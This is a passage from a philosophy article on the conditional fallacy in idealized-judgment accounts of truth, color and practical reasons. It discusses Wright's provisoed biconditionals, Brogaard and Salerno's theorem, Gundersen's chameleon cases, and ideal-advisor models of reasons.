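The derivation puts C in place of P while leaving the same C in the if-clause. This is legitimate only if a single set of conditions is ideal for judging every claim, including the claim that those very conditions obtain. Putnam denied that there is any such set. The Peircean and Putnamian biconditionals differ here in the order of their quantifiers, the expressions "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀):

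Peircean: ∃C ∀P □(P ↔ (C □→ J(P)))

Putnamian: ∀P ∃C □(P ↔ (C □→ J(P)))

The difference is like the one between "there is a key that opens every door" and "for every door, there is a key that opens it". Both are true if a building has a master key, but only the second is true if each door has its own key.

Brogaard and Salerno think the Putnamian version is much more plausible. It is difficult to imagine a single situation in which people could properly evaluate every claim. If human beings could never reach such a situation, then anti-realists, like realists, would have to admit that truth goes beyond what human beings could find out. If the judges are superhuman, the definition's theistic consequences are unsurprising, because it already assumes a godlike judge.

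On the Putnamian version, the conditions that are good for judging P may not be good for judging whether those conditions obtain. For instance, good conditions for finding out whether there is milk in the fridge might not be good for finding out whether one's eyesight is normal. So substituting C for P is no longer valid in general.

Wright replies that the derivation might still be valid in some cases. Putnam's good conditions for judging whether there is a chair in the study, which include having the lights on and not having taken drugs, also seem to be good for judging whether those same conditions hold. If they are, we can run the derivation again, and it follows from the definition that someone is in the study right now with the lights on. An anti-realist might say that checking for drugs takes something extra, such as a blood test. But we can ask whether the conditions that include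 the blood test are good for judging whether they themselves hold. Wright sees no guarantee that the answer is always no.

Brogaard and Salerno find this inconclusive. Wright has challenged the anti-realist to rule out such cases but has not shown that any exist, and the two sides could argue indefinitely about who has the burden of proof. Brogaard and Salerno also point out that the derivation only requires the good conditions for judging a claim to entail the claim, not to be equivalent to it.

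### Rea's argument

Rea (2000) argued in *Theism and Epistemic Truth‐Equivalences*, published the same year as Wright's article, that even the Putnamian version has theistic consequences. Rea's example is the claim (E) that some rational agent or community has all the evidence relevant to evaluating any statement. Brogaard and Salerno present the argument in three parts.

The first part is meant to show that the good conditions for judging E entail E. Rea assumes that good conditions for judging a claim of this kind include infallible evidence for or against it. Suppose someone is in good conditions for judging E, but E is false. That person then has infallible evidence that nobody has all the evidence. But Rea thinks only someone with all the evidence could be infallible about this, in which case E would be true after all.

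Next, Rea uses a theorem about counterfactual definitions to infer that E is true in every possible situation. Finally, E and the definition imply that an omniscient agent exists. The agent in E is in good conditions for judging every claim. If a claim is true, people in good conditions would believe it, so this agent does. And if this agent believes a claim, someone in good conditions would believe it, so the claim is true. An omniscient agent therefore exists in every possible situation. Rea calls this "near-theism", because an omniscient agent need not be God.

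Brogaard and Salerno suggest that an anti-realist could resist the first part by denying that good conditions require infallible evidence. This seems reasonable, since Putnam counted his study as a very good place to judge whether it contains a chair, even though a hologram could conceivably fool someone there. We also have plenty of ordinary evidence that nobody knows everything.

### Brogaard and Salerno's theorem

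Rea's theorem requires a claim P to be necessarily equivalent to C, the conditions that are good for judging P. Brogaard and Salerno strengthened the theorem so that C only has to entail P.

**Theorem.** If □(P ↔ (C □→ J(P))) and □(C → P), then □P.

The proof is similar to Wright's derivation:

1. Suppose that C holds. Since C entails P, P is true.
2. By the biconditional, C □→ J(P).
3. C holds, and if C held, J(P) would hold. So J(P) holds.
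4. Lines 1 to 3 establish that if C, then J(P). They use only premises that hold necessarily, so □(C → J(P)).
5. Therefore C □→ J(P). This is the same step from a necessary conditional to a counterfactual as before, and it no longer depends on the supposition that C holds.
6. By the biconditional, from right to left, P is true.
7. By the S4 principle, line 4 is itself necessary. Lines 5 and 6 follow from it and the biconditional, which is also necessary, so □P.

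Plantinga's argument is the special case in which P is the claim that C obtains, since every claim entails itself. To apply the theorem to the Putnamian version, Brogaard and Salerno needed a claim that its own good conditions obviously entail. They chose this one:

S: Conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true.

Suppose conditions are ideal for determining whether S is true. Then there is a statement, namely S, such that conditions are ideal for determining whether it is true. So S is true.

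The good conditions for judging S therefore entail S, and by the theorem S is necessary. This holds whatever "ideal" means, because the inference from "ideal for S" to "ideal for some statement" is valid on any reading. So the anti-realist cannot avoid this result by requiring less of good conditions, as in the reply to Rea. The proof is also valid in intuitionistic logic.

S is unsurprisingly true, since many people are in an excellent position to determine whether it is raining where they are. But S would have to be true in every possible situation, and conditions are ideal for determining something only if there is an agent who could determine it. The anti-realist must therefore say that there could not have been a universe without agents, although it seems obvious that life might never have begun.

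Barry Smith suggested a way to make this less alarming. If only sentences can be true, and sentences exist only where someone uses a language, then of course there are no truths without minds. There could still be facts that nobody ever puts into a sentence, such as a planet's having two moons. Brogaard and Salerno reply that their conclusion is stronger, because it rules out universes without minds altogether, and so any facts in them. They call this a form of idealism.

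However, S requires only that someone or other is well placed to judge something, so it does not amount to theism. The agent could be different in each possible situation, and none of these agents would have to know very much.

The argument resembles the knowability paradox, which Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Suppose that every truth can be known, and that P is a truth nobody knows. Then "P, and nobody knows that P" is also true. But nobody could know it, because anyone who knew the first half would make the second half false. So if every truth can be known, no truth is unknown. In Fitch's argument, as in the conditional fallacy, finding out would change the fact in question. But Fitch's argument is about what can be known and does not need a counterfactual. Intuitionists can also reply to Fitch that "no truth is unknown" does not imply "every truth is known" in their logic, a reply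 that is not available here.

### Could a universe without inquirers have existed?

Brogaard and Salerno concluded that only a massive revision of logic could save the counterfactual definition. But Moretti thinks it is enough to reject line 5 of their proof by taking the mixed view of counterfactuals with impossible if-clauses.

Brogaard and Salerno anticipated this. They replied that the anti-realist would also have to argue that good conditions for judging S are impossible, which they clearly aren't, since we are in such conditions now. Moretti answers that if good conditions for judging S are possible, then line 5 is true, and so is S, but this doesn't prove that S is *necessary*. To prove that, we need line 5 to hold in every possible situation, so good conditions for judging S would have to be possible relative to every possible situation, not just ours.

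A stronger modal logic, S5, guarantees this, because in S5 whatever is possible is necessarily possible. But Moretti thinks an anti-realist could reject S5 and cites David Armstrong's theory of possibility, on which a possible situation is a recombination of basic individuals and properties that already exist. Our universe could have lacked some basic property. Relative to a universe without that property, it would be impossible for anything to have it, because the property would not be there to recombine. So some things that are possible relative to our universe would be impossible relative to that one.

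One can also question S4, which line 7 uses. Moretti describes an argument by Nathan Salmon. A wooden table could have come from a slightly different piece of the same trunk, one millimeter further along. If it had, it could have come from a piece one millimeter further still. After a thousand such steps we reach a piece a full meter away, and a table made from that piece would seem to be a different table. So perhaps something can be possibly possible without being possible, which S4 does not allow. Moretti admits that this may be just another puzzle about vague boundaries, like how many hairs a bald man can have. Rejecting S4 would not help most anti-realists anyway. The proof uses S4 only to show that its premises are necessarily necessary. People who think the biconditional is part of the concept of truth will probably accept that it is necessarily necessary without S4, and the link between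 S and its good conditions is a matter of logic.

Girard and Moretti's *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy* (2014) investigated exactly which assumptions the theorem needs. They assumed that each situation is possible relative to itself and that no other situation is more similar to it than it is. They then proved that the version of the theorem that concludes only that P is true is valid if and only if every situation that matters to counterfactuals about a given situation is possible relative to that situation. The version that concludes that P is necessary is valid if and only if a stronger condition holds, namely that whenever one situation is possible relative to another, every situation that matters to counterfactuals about the first is possible relative to the second.

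Girard and Moretti think an anti-realist could deny both conditions. Consider a universe just like ours but with one basic individual missing. If Armstrong's theory is right, an additional basic individual is impossible relative to that universe. Yet it seems true of that universe that if it had contained one, no pig would have flown, and false that some pig would have. To count one of these counterfactuals as true and the other as false, we would have to consider situations that are not possible relative to that universe. Girard and Moretti do not endorse Armstrong's theory, and they allow that some variant of the fallacy might not depend on these conditions. Brogaard and Salerno themselves later developed an account of counterfactuals with impossible if-clauses that uses impossible worlds, but *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* proves that their account has a counterintuitive consequence.

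These replies show that the theorem depends on disputable assumptions about possibility, but they do not make the definition much more plausible, because many lifeless universes could easily have contained life. Consider a universe with the same particles and the same basic properties as ours, in which no planet ever became habitable. Even on Armstrong's theory, the particles could have come together differently and formed people well placed to judge S, so good conditions for judging S are possible relative to this universe. Line 5 is then true of it by the weaker principle that Moretti is willing to grant, even on the mixed view. The definition therefore implies that S is true there, and so that this universe has inquirers, although it has none.

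To avoid this contradiction, the anti-realist could say that the universe we just imagined is impossible, or follow Girard and Moretti and say that some situations that matter to counterfactuals about this universe are impossible relative to it. But it is hard to see why those situations would be impossible relative to the lifeless universe, when rearranging some of its particles would be enough to produce inquirers.

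## Does restricting the definition to good conditions avoid the fallacy?

Crispin Wright's answer to the conditional fallacy is to move the favorable conditions to the front of the formula:

If C holds, then P is true if and only if judges judge that P.

In symbols:

C → (P ↔ J(P))

Wright calls this a provisional biconditional or provisional equation. It is also called a provisoed biconditional, because C is now a proviso. It avoids the counterexamples to the plain biconditional, but it implies nothing about P when C does not hold.

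### The chameleon again

In the dark, C does not hold, so the provisoed biconditional implies nothing about the chameleon's color. When someone switches on a good light, the chameleon turns green, and the observers judge "The chameleon is green" to be true. "The chameleon is red" is now false and nobody judges it to be true, so truth and judgment match for both sentences.

The chameleon still changes color, but the change no longer matters because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the definition now concerns the color the animal has once good conditions obtain. The plain biconditional compared the observers' judgment in the light with the animal's color in the dark.

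If the arrow is the ordinary "if ... then" of logic, the formula is automatically true whenever C is false. Any claim that nobody ever examines in good conditions would then satisfy it, even a claim about shape. Wright therefore also words the principle as a counterfactual: if someone were to appraise P in good conditions, P would be true if and only if they would believe it. If the principle is supposed to hold necessarily, the two readings are equivalent on the standard account of counterfactuals, because both require truth and judgment to agree in every possible situation in which C holds.

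We can also work out what the repair gives up. The earlier derivation of non-interference showed that if the plain biconditional is necessary, so are these two principles:

- C → (P ↔ J(P)). Judges in good conditions are right about P.
- P ↔ (C □→ P). P is true if and only if it would be true if C held.

The converse holds too. If judges in good conditions are always right about P, then "if C held, P would be true" has the same truth-value as "if C held, judges would judge that P". Substituting one for the other in the second principle yields the plain biconditional. So the plain biconditional is equivalent to the provisoed one plus the assumption that good conditions do not interfere with the facts. The chameleon is a counterexample only to that assumption, and Wright keeps the provisoed biconditional.

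The repair also blocks Plantinga's argument that ideal inquirers must exist. With C in place of P, the provisoed biconditional becomes C → (C ↔ J(C)). It follows that ideal inquirers would judge their conditions to be ideal. But Plantinga must then infer what is true now from what they would judge, and the provisoed form allows this only if conditions are already ideal. The proof of Brogaard and Salerno's theorem fails at the same step. A universe without inquirers is no longer a problem either, because C never holds in it.

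### Carnap's match and the omniscient being

Wright traces this move to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1936 was trying to connect scientific terms such as "soluble" with observations. An obvious definition is that a thing is soluble if and only if, if someone puts it in water, it dissolves. But Carnap was working with the ordinary "if ... then" of logic, so a wooden match that burned up without ever touching water would count as soluble. Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence:

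If someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves.

The match no longer counts as soluble, but it does not count as insoluble either. Carnap accepted that such a sentence gives only part of the meaning of "soluble" and leaves some cases undetermined. Scientists can settle more of these cases by adding tests. Carnap's solution has the same form as Wright's, although his problem was not the conditional fallacy, since putting a match in water does not change whether it is soluble.

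Wright's example of the omniscient being shows why he thinks the repair is more than a technical trick. Defining truth by what such a being would believe goes wrong when P is the claim that no such being exists. Wright replaces the definition with:

Necessarily, if there were a unique omniscient being, P would be true if and only if that being believed P.

The concept of omniscience implies nothing more than this. According to Wright, the Peircean wanted to say that inquirers at the ideal limit would have the same relation to the truth as an omniscient being. The Peircean then made the same mistake in stating this claim, and can correct it without giving up anything that motivated the view.

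### Moderate internalism

Putnam called his view of truth in the 1980s internalism. Wright restates it with provisoed biconditionals and calls the result *moderate internalism*. A moderate internalist about a subject, such as color or history, accepts the following principle for every claim P in that subject:

If someone were to appraise P in conditions good enough for judging claims on that topic, then P would be true if and only if they believed P.

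A *global* moderate internalist accepts it for every claim that can be true or false.

As with the plain biconditional, "good enough" can't just mean "whatever it takes to be right about P". Wright requires that someone could in principle spell out the conditions, starting from our ordinary understanding of how to check such a claim. Scientists may add to the list of conditions, for example by discovering a new source of error in observations. Moderate internalists claim to know a priori only that there is a complete list, not everything on it.

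Wright argues that moderate internalism, like the plain biconditional, implies that a theory that is ideal by all our standards cannot be false. People who appraised such a theory in good conditions would believe it, and the biconditional with the proviso implies that their beliefs would be true.

This is convincing if someone has actually appraised the theory in good conditions. If nobody has, it follows only that the theory *would* be true if someone did. To conclude that it is true now, we must also assume that appraising it would not change the facts it describes, which the repair no longer assumes. Adding that assumption back is reasonable for a theory about the masses of particles, but less reasonable for one that includes claims about what people have and have not studied.

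Moderate internalism allows for truths that nobody can now find out. Perhaps only Lizzie Borden or a witness in the house was well placed to judge whether Borden was the killer. The principle does not require that we be able to put ourselves in that position. A witness would have had to express the claim in the present tense, but Wright thinks this makes no difference. If Ben tells Ann that someone is standing behind her, she can check by turning around, even though the person is then in front of her and she would have to describe the situation differently.

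As Wright points out, the plain biconditionals also leave room for truths like this. They do worse with claims like the ones in Fitch's paradox, such as "this pebble weighs more than ten grams, and nobody will ever rationally believe that it does". Many such claims must be true, but nobody thinking clearly in good conditions would believe one, so the plain biconditional makes them all false. The provisoed version allows such a claim to be true if nobody ever appraises it. Someone who appraises it in good conditions can weigh the pebble. If it weighs more than ten grams, that person comes to believe so, which makes the second half of the claim false. If it doesn't, the first half is false. Either way, the claim is false and a careful judge doesn't believe it, as the provisoed biconditional requires.

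Moderate internalism still excludes some possibilities. Putnam later suggested that we might be unable, even in principle, to verify that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials. A moderate internalist can agree that we may never have the necessary information, because much of it is too far away. But on this view, someone who understood how intelligent life begins and knew enough about how matter is distributed in the universe could not be wrong, even through bad luck, about whether it exists elsewhere. Wright thinks common sense supports this. We ordinarily suppose that facts escape us because we are in the wrong place or time, or because our senses and intellects are limited, and not because some barrier separates every possible mind from the world.

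### What color is the chameleon in the dark?

A witness in the Bordens' house could have changed what happened there. Suppose the killer would have waited for another day if a witness had been present. Then there would have been no murder that morning, and the witness would have judged that there was none. This is not a counterexample to the provisoed biconditional, but the biconditional does not apply to the actual morning, when there were two murders and, we may suppose, no witness.

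The revised formula constrains truth only in situations where C holds. In all other situations, any assignment of truth-values is compatible with it. Wright acknowledges this limitation, writing that the formula "cannot now be an analysis" of truth because it no longer states an equivalence between P's being true and something else.

The chameleon in the dark is one of these cases. The provisoed biconditional allows that it is red, that it is green, or that there is no fact about its color. Wright clearly does not think that all unjudged claims lack truth-values. His argument for the non-interference condition begins with a claim that is true but would become false if C held, and he accepts that the claim about the pebble can be true only if nobody properly appraises it. But his 2000 article does not explain what makes such claims true. In a 1992 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia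 of Philosophy, he describes truth-values as "bounded by the deliverances of best opinion", but such a boundary could leave many undecided.

One could try to extend the account case by case. A tomato in a dark cupboard would not change color if someone opened the door, so it seems safe to say that it is red if and only if people would judge it red with the door open. But if the tomato would not change color, then it already has the color it would have in the light. Someone who thinks that judgments in good conditions determine what color things are can't simply assume this, since nobody has judged the tomato in the cupboard.

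Another option is to add a second test, as Carnap did. We might say that surfaces with the same physical makeup have the same color. If the chameleon's skin in the dark has the makeup of skins that observers judge to be red in good light, then the chameleon is red, which is surely right. But then the animal's skin makes it red, and the observers matter only because their judgments determine which kinds of skin count as red. This is close to Pettit's view that our responses only fix what the word "red" refers to.

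### When the judgment causes the change

Restricting the definition to good conditions makes changes harmless if they happen when those conditions come about. The restriction does not help if the judgment itself causes the change, as Eline Busck Gundersen (2011) argues in *The chameleon's revenge*.

For example, suppose an attentive observer with normal eyesight is looking at a chameleon in full view and good light, so that C holds. A device scans the observer's brain and keeps the chameleon red unless the observer judges that it is red, in which case the device turns it green.

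| What the observer does | Color of the chameleon | "The chameleon is red" | Do truth and judgment agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not judge that it is red | Red | True | No |
| Judges that it is red | Green | False | No |

C holds in both rows, so moving it to the front makes no difference. The device ensures that P is true if and only if the observer does *not* judge that P, which contradicts the second half of the biconditional with the proviso. Since such a device is possible, the biconditional is not necessarily true. And since we can't tell by reflection alone that no such device is attached to a given animal, we can't know a priori that the biconditional holds for it.

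Character traits may produce the same pattern without any machinery. Suppose that modest people never think of themselves as modest, and that Clara is modest in every other respect. Then Clara is modest if and only if she does not judge that she is. A defender could leave the question to other people, whose opinions do not affect her modesty. But this would be awkward where the person concerned is supposed to be the best judge, such as on what they intend to do.

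Gundersen considers two ways of resisting counterexamples in which the response causes the change, and argues that neither is sufficient. Anyone who relies on provisoed biconditionals therefore still has to answer these counterexamples, and a reply that covers every case is hard to find.

A defender might point out that causes take time to produce their effects. If the observer judges at noon that the chameleon is red and its skin turns green a tenth of a second later, the judgment was true when the observer made it. But people usually go on believing what they have judged, so for a moment the observer would believe, in good conditions, that a green animal was red. The device could also respond to brain activity that comes just before the judgment, as Martin's electro-fink responds to an approaching conductor. The skin would then already be green when the observer made the judgment.

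The defender could avoid this by using only judgments about the past. At one minute past noon, the observer would judge what color the chameleon was at noon, and nothing the observer thinks then can change that color. This seems to me the most promising reply logically, but it defines color by judgments based on memory and photographs instead of judgments by people who are looking at the object.

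Adding to C the condition that judging the chameleon does not change its color has a different drawback, because it assumes that the chameleon has a color independently of the judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a similar condition, requiring an object's color to remain stable while people observe it, would undermine the claim that judgments determine color. With the added condition, the provisoed biconditional would also imply nothing about the chameleon with the device, even in perfect light.

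The philosopher Timothy Williamson objects that even excellent observers might occasionally make mistakes in perfect conditions, just as an excellent cyclist might occasionally fall off for no identifiable reason. Wright replies that an internalist can then use a weaker, statistical version of Wright's principle, which says that judgments in good conditions are *usually* right, with repeated trials converging on one verdict and errors isolated and unlikely. This version allows for random errors. But the errors about the chameleon with the device are not random, and repeating the observation would never produce a true judgment that it is red.

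### Later repairs

Gundersen is more optimistic in later work. *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* (2013) compares repairs by Johnston, Blackburn and Wright, develops another in which the favorable conditions are relative, and concludes that response-dependence can be defended against the conditional fallacy.

One appealing option is to let the good conditions vary from one object to another. Unexposed photographic paper darkens in daylight, so daylight need not be a good condition for judging the paper's color, even though it is for judging a tomato's. For the chameleon on the carpet, we could use a flash of light too short for the animal to react to. Observers would then judge it to be red, and even the plain biconditional would give the right result.

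Choosing the conditions is difficult. To know that a short flash suits the chameleon, we need to learn from experience how chameleons react to light. We can't replace this knowledge with a general rule, such as "use whatever lighting leaves the object's color as it is", because that rule refers to the color the object already has, so it can't be part of an explanation of how judgments determine color.

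The 2013 paper also mentions, without discussing it in detail, a repair inspired by David Lewis's revised analysis of dispositions. Lewis's idea was to consider what would happen if an object kept a relevant intrinsic property, such as its internal structure, long enough to respond to the stimulus. An analogous account of color might be:

An object is red if and only if it has some intrinsic property such that, if C held and the object kept this property, C and the property would together cause observers to judge that it is red.

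The chameleon in the dark has the right sort of skin, because observers would judge it to be red if the light came on and its skin stayed as it is. So it is red now, even though its skin would in fact change. The same reasoning applies to the chameleon with the device, because we again consider what the observer would judge if the skin did not change. This account covers both kinds of interference and also gives the unjudged chameleon a color, which the provisoed biconditional does not.

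Alexander Bird and Sungho Choi have argued that Lewis's analysis remains vulnerable to masks and mimics, like the packed glass and the angel's chalice. In *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, Gundersen (2017) proposes an explanation of why the analysis inherits these problems and assesses strategies for defending it.

Even if one of those strategies succeeds, the analysis would be hard to extend from color to truth in general. The analysis works by holding some property of the chameleon fixed while the lighting changes. But even if we held every intrinsic property of a pebble fixed, the claim "nobody will ever examine this pebble" would become false as soon as someone examined the pebble.

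## Can the judge assess a situation without being part of it?

Another family of repairs relies on the difference between being in a situation and thinking about it. The judges have ideal conditions, while the situation they assess stays as it is. For example, nobody can examine a pebble and leave it unexamined, but a judge can think about a possible world in which nobody ever examines a certain pebble, and see that "nobody will ever examine this pebble" is true there.

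### Two situations

Let w be the situation we are asking about, and let w* be a situation in which the favorable conditions hold. The repaired definition is:

P is true in w if and only if judges in w*, considering w, would judge that P holds in w.

Under the plain biconditional, the judges in w* assess w*, and we then use their verdict to settle whether P is true in w. In the two-situation form, they assess w itself. Turning on the light still makes the chameleon green in w*, but the judges assess what color it is in w, where it is sitting in the dark.

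| Claim | True in w? | Verdict if the judges assess w* | Verdict if the judges assess w |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chameleon is red" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Nobody will ever examine this pebble" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Ideal conditions for inquiry obtain" | No | Yes | No |

The last row shows why Plantinga's argument fails against this definition. Ideal inquirers would believe that their own conditions were ideal, but that belief is about w*. When they consider our situation, they judge that its conditions are not ideal, so it does not follow that ideal inquirers exist. They can also consider a lifeless universe and judge that it contains no inquirers.

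Unlike Wright's provisoed biconditional, the two-situation form also applies to claims that nobody ever examines, so it assigns a color to the chameleon in the dark. Even Gundersen's device, which changes the animal's color in response to a judgment, doesn't create a problem for it, because the device reacts to an observer in w, the situation being assessed, and the judges whose verdict counts are in a different situation.

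The table assumes that the judges in w* know what w is like. That assumption seems harmless in ethics, where philosophers first worked out this repair.

### From example to advice

Many philosophers have held that a person's life goes best when they get what they would want if fully informed. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, credits Henry Sidgwick with perhaps the first explicit formulation of this view. In Sidgwick's version, a person's future good is what they would want now if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of their options.

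Sobel points out that a fully informed person has no use for more information, but the rest of us can still benefit from learning something. Full information might also give someone a refined palate and a strong preference for an expensive wine that they currently can't tell from a cheap one. It is implausible that the expensive wine is much better for them as they are. Becoming fully informed changes people so much that what is good for them changes too, which Sobel recognizes as an instance of the problem Shope described.

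Peter Railton proposed a different account in 1986. Let A be the actual person and A+ the same person with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Railton defined A's good as what A+ would want A to want or pursue, given A's actual situation. A+ already has full information and so has no interest in going to the library, but can still want A to go.

Michael Smith, in *Ethics and the A Priori*, distinguishes two models of what people have reason to do. On the *example model*, A should do what A+ would want to do in A+'s own circumstances. On the *advice model*, A should do what A+ would want A to do in A's circumstances. Smith uses "evaluating world" for the situation in which A+ forms a desire and "evaluated world" for the situation the desire is about. These correspond to w* and w.

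Smith's main illustration adapts a case from Gary Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash the winner in the face with a racket. If the player were fully rational, the anger would be gone, and the player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. On the example model, the angry player therefore has reason to do the same. But the angry player could not resist swinging the racket once within reach of the winner. A fully rational adviser would take this into account and want the player to smile politely and leave as soon as possible.

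García Duque (2019), in *The Concept of ‘Rationality’ in the Practical Sphere*, doubts that the two models differ. If the player is calm enough to deliberate and take advice, nothing seems to prevent the adviser from recommending a handshake. People teach good sportsmanship because they expect losers to control themselves, and many do. Both models do recommend the handshake for a player who can keep calm, so the objection is right about that case. But Smith's player can't keep calm, and the models then disagree because the player's temper counts as part of the circumstances only on the advice model. The objection still shows how much the advice depends on what the adviser believes about the player.

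The model's answer also depends on who the adviser is. If two fully rational advisers wanted different things for the same person, the model would give no single answer. Smith therefore holds that there are reasons only if everyone's desires would converge under full idealization. Overton (1996), reviewing the article in which Smith argued for this, saw no reason why some of a person's arbitrary desires could not survive idealization. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still defends a similar theory of value but thinks the original approach to it fails. Convergence is less of a worry when judging a chameleon's color, because people with normal eyesight mostly agree about color.

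### What the advice model costs

Many philosophers who define reasons in this way are *internalists*, who think that a person's reasons must be able to motivate that person. In Bernard Williams's version, people have a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations they already have. The example model fits this idea well because it defines people's reasons as whatever would move them if they were rational, but it commits the conditional fallacy.

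Robert Johnson pressed the resulting dilemma in articles from 1997 and 1999. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015) quotes a passage from the later article in which Johnson describes a typical case of the fallacy. The claim under analysis is obviously true, but the counterfactual's if-clause is incompatible with its then-clause. For instance, an ignorant person has a reason to look something up, but being fully informed is incompatible with wanting to look it up.

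The advice model avoids this problem but loses the link between reasons and motivation. Johnson argued in 1997 that the adviser's desire is not a desire to *do* anything. The calm adviser wants the angry player to leave the court, but isn't on the court and so can't leave it. The angry player may not want to leave. So there can be a reason for leaving that motivates neither the calm adviser nor the angry player to leave, and an internalist is supposed to deny that there are such reasons.

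Sobel accepts this consequence and rejects internalism. He calls a reason *fragile* if A has it but A+ lacks it. For example, people may be glad to have tried a certain food once but never want it again. Someone who knows the taste would recommend it to someone who doesn't, but wouldn't want to eat it themselves. According to Sobel, our desires may still determine our reasons even if those reasons can't always motivate us.

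In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) replies to Johnson and Sobel by specifying what the adviser must hold fixed, including the person's capabilities and *unmotivated* desires, which don't rest on other desires. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to them, contains petrol. The adviser keeps the desire for a gin and tonic but drops the desire to drink from this glass, because it rests on a false belief. Since good advice starts from desires the person already has, there is always some possible situation in which the person follows it for the right reason. This restores a link with motivation, though a weaker one than the example model offers.

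Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, defends Williams differently, by idealizing the person less. People can go to the library because they realize that they don't know something. To be moved by their ignorance, they need to know that they are ignorant, but they don't need to know everything else.

Sobel suspects that some reasons are so fragile that nobody could have them and be moved by them at the same time. Robertson points out that even this would not refute Williams, who claims only that someone who has a reason *could* be moved by it. "If P, then possibly Q" can be true even though P and Q cannot both hold. In Salmon's example, a table made from one piece of wood could perhaps have been made from a slightly different piece instead, but not from both.

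However, Robertson also has an example that seems to count against Williams's view. Emma's brain makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma surely has a reason to take it, but no version of Emma who deliberated soundly would want to. An outside adviser can still want Emma to take the pill.

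One might try to restore the link with motivation by letting the adviser talk to the person. Kate Manne proposed that people have a reason to do something only if they would end up motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with them. Hyun objects that this brings back the conditional fallacy. Ms. Introvert hasn't spoken to anyone for a long time and is lonely, so she has an excellent reason to call an old friend. But any conversation exhausts her for weeks. After talking to the adviser, she would no longer be lonely and would be too exhausted to want to call anyone.

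Manne suggests that some conversations can be very short. The adviser could tell the gin drinker only that the glass doesn't contain what they think and that they should find out what is in it. This works for the gin drinker, who then wants to check, but even the shortest conversation exhausts Ms. Introvert. The two-situation form works only if nothing the judge does affects the situation being assessed.

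None of this has to be a problem for someone who wants to define color or truth. The chameleon doesn't have to be moved by the judges' verdict, and nobody in the dark room has to hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) attributes to Matthew Bedke a puzzle about why a more rational version of a person would have any desires about what the actual person does. That doesn't have to be a problem either, because for judgments about color we can stipulate that the judges consider the question.

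### Rigidifying on actual responses

Another way to keep idealization from changing the answer is to fix whose responses count. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity (1995)* sets out a general scheme for such accounts. For example, an act might be wrong if and only if it is disposed to produce disapproval in beings of kind B under conditions C, where B and C are left to be filled in. *Rigidifying* means filling in B with people as they actually are, so that we use our actual dispositions to assess every possible situation, including those in which people have different ones. This is the common reply to Blackburn's objection about cruelty to animals.

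The rigidified account also works for color. If a drug in the water supply made tomatoes look gray to everyone, tomatoes would still be red on this account, because they would look red to people with the eyesight we actually have.

In the 1989 symposium on value, David Lewis defined values as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He thought that rigidifying this definition makes the worry about different dispositions harder to express but does not remove it. People who valued quite different things could use the word "valuable" exactly as we do, and rigidify on their own dispositions. They would then be right, in their language, to call those things valuable.

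Even if rigidifying on the observers works for value, it does not help with the chameleon. When the light comes on, the animal changes but the observers' eyesight does not, so people with our actual eyes would judge that it was green. To get the right answer, we would have to fix what the judgment is *about* by asking whether the observers would judge that the chameleon is red in the actual situation, which is the two-situation form again.

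### Properties that the object keeps

Lewis's 1997 treatment of finkish dispositions holds something about the object fixed instead. In the color version described earlier, the chameleon is red because its skin, if it stayed as it is, would cause observers in good light to judge it red.

But on the same analysis, the chameleon also seems to be green. Its reflexes are as much a part of it as its skin. If the light came on and the chameleon kept those reflexes, they would turn it green, and the light and the reflexes would together cause observers to judge it green. So it has an intrinsic property of the kind that makes a thing green, and on this analysis it has two colors at once. Martin's wire doesn't raise this difficulty, because the electro-fink is separate from the wire.

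A defender could allow only the surface's current properties and exclude mechanisms that would change it. This gives the right answer, but it relies on already knowing that an animal's color belongs to its skin and not to its nervous system.

On the theory that Pettit and Jackson favor, our responses matter earlier, in settling which property the word "red" refers to. According to *Response-Dependence Theories*, the biconditional then holds because of what a property must be like to deserve the name "red", so it covers only properties available for us to name. The word can even refer rigidly to a physical property, such as a way of reflecting light, so that it refers to that property in every possible situation.

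The chameleon then presents no problem. People fixed the reference of "red" by looking at tomatoes, blood and other things that keep their color in daylight. The chameleon in the dark has the same kind of surface, so it is red without anyone having to judge it from inside or outside the room. It turns green when the light comes on.

This is the most satisfying of the three treatments for color, but it gives judges a much smaller role, because their responses settle only what "red" means, while the chameleon's color depends on its skin. The idea is also hard to extend to truth in general. If our best judgments fix the reference of "true" to some property that true claims share, such as describing things as they are, then any claim with that property is true, whatever ideal judges would think of it. A metaphysical realist, who holds that truth is independent of our ways of finding out, could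 readily agree.

### What does the outside judge know?

The two-situation form leaves the verdict to the judges, and it can at least be stated for any claim. But the judges can't look at the chameleon, because no one can see from one possible situation into another. Smith pictures an idealized self looking from one world into another, a metaphor that García Duque finds misleading. To consider w, the judges need a description of it, and whoever states the definition has to say what the description contains.

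Suppose that the description includes the sentence "the chameleon is red". The judges will then judge that it is red, but only because we told them so. The definition now amounts to this:

The chameleon is red in w if and only if judges who know that it is red in w would judge that it is red in w.

This is true, but it would be just as true of squareness or the mass of the moon, and it explains nothing about color.

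Suppose instead that the description leaves out color words and gives the proportion of light that the chameleon's skin reflects at each wavelength. The judges must then infer the color. They may know from experience that surfaces that reflect mostly long wavelengths look red in daylight, and conclude that the skin is red. But color scientists blind from birth could draw the same conclusion from the same data. The judges' authority came from good eyesight and good light, and neither is directly involved in this inference.

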